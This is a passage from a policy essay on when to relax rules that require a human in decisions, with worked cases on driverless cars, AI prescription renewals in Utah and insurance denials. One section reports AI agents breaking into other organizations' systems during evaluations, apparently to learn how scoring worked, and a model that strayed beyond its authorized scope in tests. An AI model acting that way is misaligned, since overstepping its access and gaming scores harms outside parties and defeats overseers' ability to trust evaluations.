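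The same reasoning applies to human review. Suppose caseworkers spend ten minutes on each claim, and a recession doubles the number of claims. The agency doubles its staff so that each claim still gets ten minutes. When the recession ends and claims fall to their old level, the agency could keep everyone and spend twenty minutes on each claim. If that seems worth the salaries, the agency probably should have been spending more than ten minutes before the recession.

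Suppose instead that the number of claims halves and the agency moves half its caseworkers to other jobs, again keeping ten minutes for each claim. When the number of claims rises to its old level, each will get only five minutes unless the caseworkers come back. If five minutes seems good enough, ten was probably too many.

Someone might let the extra staff go in the first case and bring the old staff back in the second. That person really thinks ten minutes is about right, with all the costs included, and the double reversal test gives no reason to change it. Bostrom and Ord accept such answers. They agree, for example, that it could be sensible not to make everyone four inches taller, since the change would bring few benefits and would require new clothes, vehicles and buildings.

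### Transition costs, settled expectations and risk

A defender of today's amount of review can concede that it isn't ideal and still oppose changing it. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which few people doubt is better but which might cost the United States too much to adopt. An agency that replaces caseworkers with AI has to buy software, rewrite its procedures and handle the appeals that follow. If this costs $5 million and saves $1 million a year, the agency breaks even after five years.

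Bostrom and Ord reply that such costs occur once, while the benefits are permanent. That is less certain for AI, because the agency might have to replace the software and repeat much of the work before the five years are up. The cost of switching is therefore a better argument against frequent changes than against one lasting change.

People also make plans around existing rules. Caseworkers train for their jobs, and firms spend money to comply. These plans are a good reason to give notice and phase in a change to the rules, as the railroad arbitrators did for long-serving firemen, but they rarely justify keeping a rule forever. New caseworkers who know that the law is about to change can't claim the same expectations.

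The last reply is that changing the amount of review is risky. Bostrom and Ord point out that a change can turn out better than expected as well as worse, so uncertainty is a reason to keep the status quo only if the expected losses from changing it exceed the expected gains. Their argument is right when someone has to make a final decision now, but it leaves out the option of deciding later with better information.

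### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out the value of waiting in 1974. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a landowner could turn into farmland. The crops have a known value, but nobody yet knows what the forest's plants and animals are worth. Later discoveries are useless if the owner has already cut the forest down, whereas an owner who waits can still cut it down and will make a better-informed choice.

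Repealing a limit on AI can be similar. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the benefits software is sound. If it is, repealing the caseworker requirement yields 10 units of benefit in the first year and 100 afterwards. If it is unsound, permanent repeal loses 300 units. Keeping the requirement counts as zero.

| Choice | Result if sound (80%) | Result if unsound (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
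| Repeal now, permanently | 110 | −300 | 28 |
| Wait a year, learn which it is, then decide | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then repeal permanently | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Repeal now, and undo it after a year if unsound | 110 | −10 | 86 |

Permanent repeal is worth 0.8 × 110 − 0.2 × 300 = 28. That is better than never repealing, so permanent repeal would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But waiting a year is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, because the agency would by then know whether the software was sound and would repeal the requirement only if it was.

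The gain comes entirely from the information. If *B* is the benefit of repeal after the first year, which is either 100 or −300, the value of learning it before deciding is

E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0)

where E means the expected value. The first term is 80, and the second is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so the information is worth 60. Waiting also gives up an expected 8 units from the first year, which leaves a net gain of 52. As Fisher showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), the value of the information can never be negative, and the result doesn't depend on disliking risk.

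If nobody learns anything during the year, waiting is worth only 20, which is less than repealing at once. To learn anything, the agency would have to run the software alongside its caseworkers, without acting on its results, and compare those results with the caseworkers' decisions. A law that bans even this kind of trial removes the main reason for waiting.

The example also assumes that the year's trial gives a conclusive answer, that repeal will still be possible afterwards, and that a unit of benefit next year is worth as much as one now. It measures wrongful refusals, staff costs and delays on a single scale. Where repeal can be undone, it assumes that any failure becomes obvious within the year, and that the loss of 10 includes both the harm done and any losses from reversing the repeal.

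When those assumptions hold, repealing now and undoing it if necessary is worth 86, slightly more than waiting. It remains the better choice as long as a failed repeal loses less than 40. The easier a repeal is to undo, the less confident people need to be before trying it. With the gains and losses in the example, permanent repeal is better than waiting only if the chance that the software is sound exceeds about 97 percent, which resembles the standard of proof in a criminal trial. If repeal can be undone at a loss of 10, the threshold falls to 50 percent, the ordinary civil standard.

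A repeal is often hard to undo. A legislature can pass the old law again in a week, but the experienced caseworkers may have left and the remaining ones may have lost skill. When a rule restrains the government, the officials who benefited from its repeal may be the ones who would have to restore it. Repealing such a rule should require proof close to the higher standard, while a trial in one benefits office that keeps its caseworkers needs much less.

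Working out when to act may still matter less than judging what is at stake. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting justified somewhat more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Similarly, people who disagree about how bad it is to wrongly refuse a benefit claim may reach different conclusions even if they calculate the value of waiting well.

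### How well tests predict conduct in use

A year of testing may not give a certain answer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during evaluations, going well beyond what anyone had authorized. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's case and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. If a system focuses on the scoring instead of the task, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave in an ordinary job.

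These agents could take many steps on their own and use other software. A program that only scores benefit claims can't break into anything, so the incidents are weak evidence about it. They are more relevant to an agent that reads claimants' files, sends emails and updates payment records. Its developer might show that it decides past claims accurately without showing that it follows its instructions, so an agency would need separate evidence of each. A caseworker who approves each decision might still miss a breach, because it could happen in a database the caseworker never opens.

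Tests can also find such problems in time. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned release after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Waiting for the tests was worthwhile because they revealed this problem.

Suppose the year's trial of the benefits software would catch only half of unsound systems but never reject a sound one. Waiting is then worth 50 instead of 80, which is still more than the 28 from permanent repeal. Waiting would remain better even if the trial caught only 14 percent of unsound systems. If the agency notices only half of the problems that arise in use, and the rest cause the full loss of 300, the value of a repeal that can be undone drops from 86 to 57. An unreliable test is therefore a reason both to hesitate before a change and to keep checking after it.

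### People who can't afford the wait

The first-year benefit of 10 represents the gain to people whom the existing process treats badly, and it may be much too low. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 8,000 of 100,000 valid claims a year, and sound software would wrongly refuse 5,000. Each year of delay leaves 3,000 more people without money they are entitled to. If the first-year benefit of sound software were above 75, even permanent repeal would be better than waiting for a perfect test, despite the one-in-five chance of losing 300.

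Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. A claimant who loses her home during a year-long trial of the software may not get it back even if the trial succeeds. An agency can reduce this harm by using the software only to approve claims that caseworkers have refused, but it would have to accept that some approvals will be wrong.

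These people are easy to overlook because wrongful refusals by caseworkers are routine, while the first one by software may make the news. Anyone comparing the two should count their errors in the same way. A company that wants to replace caseworkers should have to disclose its test results and any incidents of its system exceeding its instructions, since nobody else has the full record. The agency should have to measure how often its caseworkers are wrong. If it has never done so, it shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt merely because it already uses caseworkers.

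## Choosing to keep, rewrite or repeal a rule, with two worked cases

Besides keeping or repealing a rule, a legislature that has applied these tests can require a particular result instead of human involvement, move the human to another point in the process, or suspend the rule for a trial period.

### Five choices

Keeping a rule makes sense when its justification would still hold if a machine were more accurate, as with the requirement that citizens judge a criminal defendant. A rule that people defend only on grounds of accuracy is worth keeping for as long as the person it requires prevents more harm than they cause.

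If a regulator can measure the result a rule is meant to achieve, it can require that result and leave the method open. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles meant to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Fruits and colleagues would test whether a car, with or without a steering wheel, can stay in its lane, avoid obstacles and respond to traffic signals. This approach doesn't suit criminal sentencing, because no later event shows that a sentence was right.

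Humans can also review appeals, random samples or the system as a whole instead of every decision. Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, compares case-by-case approval with Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of each self-propelled vehicle. Palmer, who works in cyber security, would rely on testing before use, live monitoring and automatic shutdowns. These safeguards suit decisions that are numerous and easy to reverse. For a small class of serious decisions, he would keep a human who can hear the person affected and change the outcome. He also suggests having a different AI model review the first one's work, but he offers no measurements, and two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

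A waiver or pilot fits when the evidence is thin, a trial could improve it, and the government could still go back to the old rule. It needs an end date, because otherwise it effectively repeals the rule without a vote. Fruits and colleagues cite US commercial spaceflight as a model. In 2004 Congress let the Federal Aviation Administration license launches but barred it from writing safety rules for the people on board unless a serious incident occurred, so that flight data could accumulate first. Congress originally set this ban to expire in 2012 and has since extended it to 2028, although Fruits and colleagues describe it as lasting until 2023. An end date does little unless someone has to show, when it arrives, that the trial answered the question.

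Repeal is appropriate when the human a rule requires no longer does anything useful in any case the rule covers. Few rules meet that test. Even the foot-brake standard still makes sense for cars with drivers, so the regulator should narrow it rather than repeal it.

### Calabresi's proposal for old statutes

Calabresi worried about statutes that survive through inertia, so he wanted courts to treat statutes somewhat as they treat their own precedents. A judge would ask whether an old statute still fits the surrounding body of law and whether it would probably still have majority support. If it failed both tests, the court could modify it, refuse to apply it, or threaten to do so unless the legislature acted. The legislature could always pass the statute again, but the burden of assembling a majority would shift from the law's opponents to its supporters. Calabresi also argued that judges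 already disposed of laws they thought outdated, by straining their wording or finding constitutional defects, and that doing so openly would be more honest.

Critics reply that updating statutes is the legislature's job. Under the US Constitution, a statute stays in force even after it loses support. Judges have no good way to tell whether a law would pass today, and unelected federal judges could easily mistake their own opinion for the country's. Passing a law again is also as hard as repealing one, so the legislature might fail to restore a popular statute that a court had set aside.

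Calabresi tried a milder version after he became a federal appeals judge. In *Quill v. Vacco* (1996), he voted to strike down New York's nineteenth-century ban on assisted suicide but would have let the state reenact it with a current justification. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision the following year.

For limits on AI, Calabresi's proposal is most attractive where a rule has no defenders, but agencies can often deal with those rules themselves. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle standards, told Google that it could read "driver" in several standards as meaning the self-driving system. But one standard required a brake operated by foot, which software can't do, so that standard needed an amendment or an exemption. A court with the powers Calabresi proposes could have ignored the wording, but it would have had no engineers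 and no way to run tests. It could more safely apply the old rule while asking the legislature to reconsider it.

### What a pilot has to measure

Utah has gone unusually far in suspending rules for AI. A 2024 law, SB 149, created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can, by agreement, temporarily waive state requirements for a company while it collects data. According to National Law Review, these agreements can include restitution to users, time to correct violations, and fines. The most disputed agreement lets software from Doctronic, a New York company, renew prescriptions.

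A pilot should measure the harm the rule exists to prevent, whether it comes from acting or from failing to act. For prescriptions, that means counting patients injured by a renewal and patients who went without a drug they needed. The pilot also needs a comparison group, ideally created by randomly assigning willing patients to the software or the ordinary process. Agreement between the software and a physician is easier to count, but they can agree and both be wrong.

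The number of patients limits what a pilot can show. If none of *n* patients comes to serious harm, the highest rate of harm still consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*

Under Doctronic's agreement, physicians check every decision for the first 250 patients and then for the next 1,000. If no patient were seriously harmed, that would rule out rates of serious harm above about 1.2 percent after the first group and about 0.24 percent after both. At a rate of 0.24 percent, software serving 100,000 patients a year would still seriously harm 240 of them. A pilot of this size can reveal a bad system, but it is too small to establish that serious harm is rare.

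Whoever runs the trial shouldn't profit from the result. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, pays technology companies a share of the spending they prevent by screening treatment requests. A licensed clinician has to make any refusal, but the company organizing the review still gains from it. In Utah, the early data came from Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has since started an independent review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state's newest health pilots have outside evaluators.

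The state should also decide in advance what would end the pilot. Doctronic's contract lists measures such as agreement with physicians but sets no pass mark (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The office can cancel at any time for any reason, which helps in an emergency but gives the public no way to tell whether the pilot is failing. Better conditions would pause the pilot after any serious injury that a competent clinician would have prevented, and end it if the rate of harm clearly exceeded that in the comparison group.

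A later Utah agreement sets more definite terms. In October 2026, the state approved Nolla Health's app, which prescribes acne creams and gels. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app can move to lighter supervision only if its decisions match those of reviewing physicians in at least 95 percent of cases and it misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who should not have the drug. The first phase covers 100 patients. If only ten of them had a disqualifying condition, an app that misses a quarter of such patients on average could still catch all ten. The state could learn more by also testing the app on invented patients with known conditions.

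### Where the human-driver rule came from

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that covers most of Europe and many other countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. It defines a driver as a person, including anyone who guides cattle along a road.

Governments have amended it twice for automation. The first change, which took effect in 2016, allowed driving aids that meet UN vehicle standards or that the driver can override or switch off. The second, in force since July 2022, leaves the original sentence requiring a driver in place but treats the requirement as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated system that complies with national rules. This applies only in countries that have passed the necessary rules.

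The United States never joined this treaty, but its vehicle standards also assume a human driver. They call for a foot brake, a key-locking system and audible warnings against theft. A manufacturer can seek an exemption, normally for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year, by showing that its vehicle is equally safe. General Motors applied for one in January 2018 for a self-driving car. NHTSA took 15 months to ask for public comment and still hadn't decided when the company withdrew its application in 2020, according to Fruits and colleagues.

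NHTSA has since begun to change the standards themselves, which the 2025 request in the Federal Register also described as built for human drivers. It revised its crash-protection rules in 2022 to accommodate vehicles without steering wheels. In September 2025 it announced plans to update the standards on gear selection, windshields and lights. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill under discussion in early 2026, would raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles. State laws vary more. Texas has treated the owner of an automated driving system as its operator since 2017, and a 2025 law also requires commercial driverless services to get state authorization. New York's traffic code still requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel.

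The original rule is an accident by the historical test, because nobody in 1968 chose a human over software. It therefore deserves no deference on that choice. The 2022 amendment deserves some, since governments wrote its conditions with automated vehicles in mind.

### Crash rates with and without a driver

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs a large driverless taxi service and publishes unusually detailed data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same cities. The study covered driving up to January 2025. It took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the mileage from Waymo itself.

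| Crashes | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All types, with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Between vehicles at intersections, with any injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The first interval is wide because Waymo had only two such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 13. The company's own update through September 2025 covered 127 million miles and showed about 90 percent fewer serious crashes.

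Insurance claims support the same conclusion. In 2024, researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo staff, examined 25.3 million driverless miles. They found that the driverless cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in the same areas. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent compared with people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

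Waymo employees helped write both studies. Mandatory crash reports and claims by other people make it harder for the company to skew the results in its favor, but outsiders should still repeat the analysis. The data also cover too little driving to settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the formula above, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower, and more if anyone died.

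Crash rates also leave out some failures. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The same month, many Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco when a power cut put out the traffic lights.

Having humans drive Waymo's cars in those cities again would very probably increase injuries. The data don't show what a human supervising the software would add, and they are weak evidence about other companies' cars or about trucks on icy highways.

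### The driver rule on the remaining tests

A driver doesn't judge anyone, so hearings and role reversal hardly matter here, but answerability does. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. California had already passed a law allowing officers to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance starting in July 2026. The UK act likewise makes a company answer for how its vehicle drives.

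People in the car can also do more than drive it. In October 2023, a driverless car from General Motors' Cruise division hit a San Francisco pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A human driver would probably have realized that she was under the car. This is a reason to require better sensors and a fast response from staff, which a responsible company can supply. The reasons other than accuracy therefore support imposing duties on the company, but not requiring a driver in every car.

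A fleet gives its operator powers that independent drivers lack, such as tracking passengers or stopping every car at once. Competition and limits on data would reduce those powers more directly than hiring drivers. The 1968 rule shows little sign of capture, but the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, has sought a new rule requiring a human in every automated vehicle over 10,000 pounds. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed both. The capture test is inconclusive for trucks because the weight threshold is as consistent with protecting union jobs as with safety, since heavy trucks do more damage.

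A company should carry the burden of proof separately for each new system and setting, because it holds the data. It should need good evidence to start a city fleet, but not certainty, because a fleet is easy to stop. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks after the crash, partly because, according to the regulator, the company had misrepresented safety information.

The rule should therefore be rewritten to require a set level of safety, a named responsible company and crash reports. Where a company can't show that its system meets the safety standard, the law should still require a human driver.

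### Renewing a prescription in Utah

US pharmacists once had wide freedom to refill prescriptions for as long as customers wanted. In 1951 Congress passed the Durham-Humphrey Amendment, which reserved certain drugs for people with a prescription from a licensed practitioner and required the prescriber to authorize refills. Congress rejected unsupervised refills, but it could not have considered software that screens patients for side effects. The history supports having a check on refills, but it doesn't show that a clinician must perform it.

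Under the Utah agreement, Doctronic's software can renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The software can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It verifies the patient's identity, examines a photograph of the label and checks a national prescription database. It then asks about symptoms, other drugs, allergies and recent tests, and passes difficult cases to a physician. After the first 1,250 patients, physicians would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

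In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who renew without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash. A clinician would have to determine whether the drug was the cause.

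According to Doctronic's proposal, however, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The board may be right about what clinicians should do, and the company may be right about what they often do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered a version of this problem when it asked whether to make the software consult a patient's full health record. It weighed the advantages of the record against how little information clinicians commonly have when they renew prescriptions. Comparing the software with ordinary practice is the right way to judge the pilot, but it would require measuring how often ordinary renewals go wrong.

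In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the rest, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one physician approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. That figure overstates how well the software did, because only disputed renewals got a second review, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it.

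The software was also cautious. Physicians thought 31 percent of the clinical cases it passed to them didn't need to go to a human. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but it would change the error rates, so the earlier results would no longer describe the system in use.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate. But the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, and outside testers had found weaknesses that a dishonest user might exploit. On accuracy, the results justify continuing the trial under supervision, but they can't show that the software is as safe as a clinician.

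The reasons that don't depend on accuracy are weak here. The patient has asked for the drug and can demand a physician at any point. The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance for the software, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Each renewal still carries a clinician's name, but the state has promised not to discipline clinicians merely for lending their names. Their names therefore add almost no accountability, and the company's name would be clearer.

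In terms of power, the interests involved favor letting AI renew prescriptions. Doctronic charges $4 for each renewal, and clinicians lose a chore that many dislike, though some also lose a paid visit. The approved list runs from vitamin D and laxatives to blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Requiring the same approval for all these drugs doesn't match their risks very closely, and neither does the pilot's reduction of supervision for all of them on the same schedule.

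The way Utah introduced the pilot was itself a problem, because the board learned of it only after it was running. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), points out that practicing specialists had vetted the plan, that the board's role was advisory, and that physicians were still approving every renewal. The state later dropped two drugs from the list. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's reviews.

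Utah's legislature authorized these waivers, but it can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled it won't intervene. The pilot could end if the FDA changed its policy, and Congress hasn't voted to authorize the pilot.

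The burden of proof should depend on the drug. Delay can do harm, since all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal, and patients who run out of a drug can become seriously ill. For low-risk drugs, a temporary waiver with sampling is reasonable. For blood thinners and similar drugs, a physician should keep approving renewals until a trial with a comparison group shows that this is unnecessary.

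A successful pilot should lead to a new statute, because the Doctronic waiver only postpones the legislators' decision. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Legislators could make that decision through either of two proposals. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the House in January 2025, would let AI prescribe where a state authorizes it and the federal drug regulator has approved the system. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a draft from an advocacy group, would license AI as a type of healthcare provider, with compulsory insurance and a right to human review.

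First prescriptions need separate proof, because no clinician has ever decided that the patient should have the drug. Nolla's pilot covers only eight acne treatments applied to the skin, so the likely harm is small. But the company charges about $5 a month for the app and about $50 for custom-mixed medicines, according to HealthDay, so the evaluators should look for patients who didn't need the treatment the app chose.

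### Denying a claim for treatment

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, easily passes the historical test because it was a deliberate response to automation. Since January 2025 it has barred health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision, using the patient's own records and circumstances. The state already required a licensed professional for such denials, so the law confirmed that this protection still applied when insurers used software.

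SB 1120's effect on accuracy is less certain. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported that 13 percent of a sample of treatment requests denied by private Medicare plans had met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed that account and described the process as a way to pay routine claims faster. Both findings predate SB 1120, but they show that a doctor's signature doesn't guarantee a medical judgment.

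The law usefully lets software approve care by itself and requires a professional to review only the denials it proposes. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 denials, of which 130 are wrong. A physician as skilled as the reviewer in the earlier error calculation, who corrects 40 percent of errors and overturns 3 percent of correct outputs, would reverse 52 wrongful denials and approve 26 requests that should have been denied. Wrongful denials would fall from 130 to 78. Review of this kind can waste money, but it can't create a wrongful denial as long as the insurer lets the software's approvals stand. If the physician spends only a second on each case, however, review adds expense without changing any decisions, so the accuracy test supports the rule only where reviewers have time to read the cases.

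The patient also needs a responsible human more than someone renewing a prescription does, because a company is refusing her something she wants and may badly need. Her own doctor can argue with the insurer's doctor, who could lose their license. This gives the rule some support beyond accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the decision-maker must be human, because software could also give reasons and consider a reply.

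The argument about power is stronger. An insurer saves money when it refuses care, and software makes each refusal nearly free. According to KFF, a health policy research group, patients in private Medicare plans appealed fewer than 12 percent of denials in 2023, though the plans reversed more than 80 percent of the denials that were appealed. If patients appealed wrongful denials at that rate, about 88 percent of those denials would stand even if every appeal against them succeeded. Moving human review to the appeal stage would therefore fail here. Requiring a professional to review each denial makes refusing care more expensive, though only slightly if the professional hardly looks at the case.

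The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the law, and doctors earn more when insurers approve treatment. But the law restricts the decisions that can deprive a patient of care and does not restrict automated approvals. Its limits match the risk to patients, so it does well on the capture test.

The insurer should bear the burden of proof. It has the records and gains from denials, and a patient who misses treatment may not get a second chance. California should keep the rule and strengthen it by making insurers publish how long reviewers spend on cases and how often they overrule the software. An outside physician should also examine a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

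### Comparing the verdicts

Both medical rules reserve a decision for a clinician, but a renewal grants the patient's request and a denial refuses it. A renewal system that earns money from approvals will mostly err by renewing drugs that should have been stopped, while an insurer will tend to err by refusing to pay for treatments it should have covered.

| Rule | Verdict | What would reverse it | Where reasonable judges would part |
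|---|---|---|---|
| A car must have a human driver | Require a level of safety instead, proved for each system and setting | Independent data showing more deaths or serious injuries than human drivers cause on the same roads | The burden of proof, because the evidence on deaths is still thin |
| A clinician must approve a prescription renewal | Waive it temporarily for low-risk drugs and keep it for dangerous ones | A trial showing more harm with software for low-risk drugs, or no more harm for dangerous ones | Accuracy, because the answer depends on whether the comparison is with good practice or common practice |
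| A clinician must make an insurance denial | Keep it and measure the review | A trial in which software, with automatic outside review of its denials, wrongly refuses fewer patients | The reasons beyond accuracy, because some people think a refusal of care needs a responsible human |

Better data could eventually settle the dispute about drivers, because people on both sides want fewer deaths. A randomized trial could narrow the dispute about renewals, though the state would still have to decide whether software should match the care patients now get or the care the medical board thinks they should get. The trial in the last row might not persuade someone who thinks a sick person is owed a human decision before an insurer turns her away.
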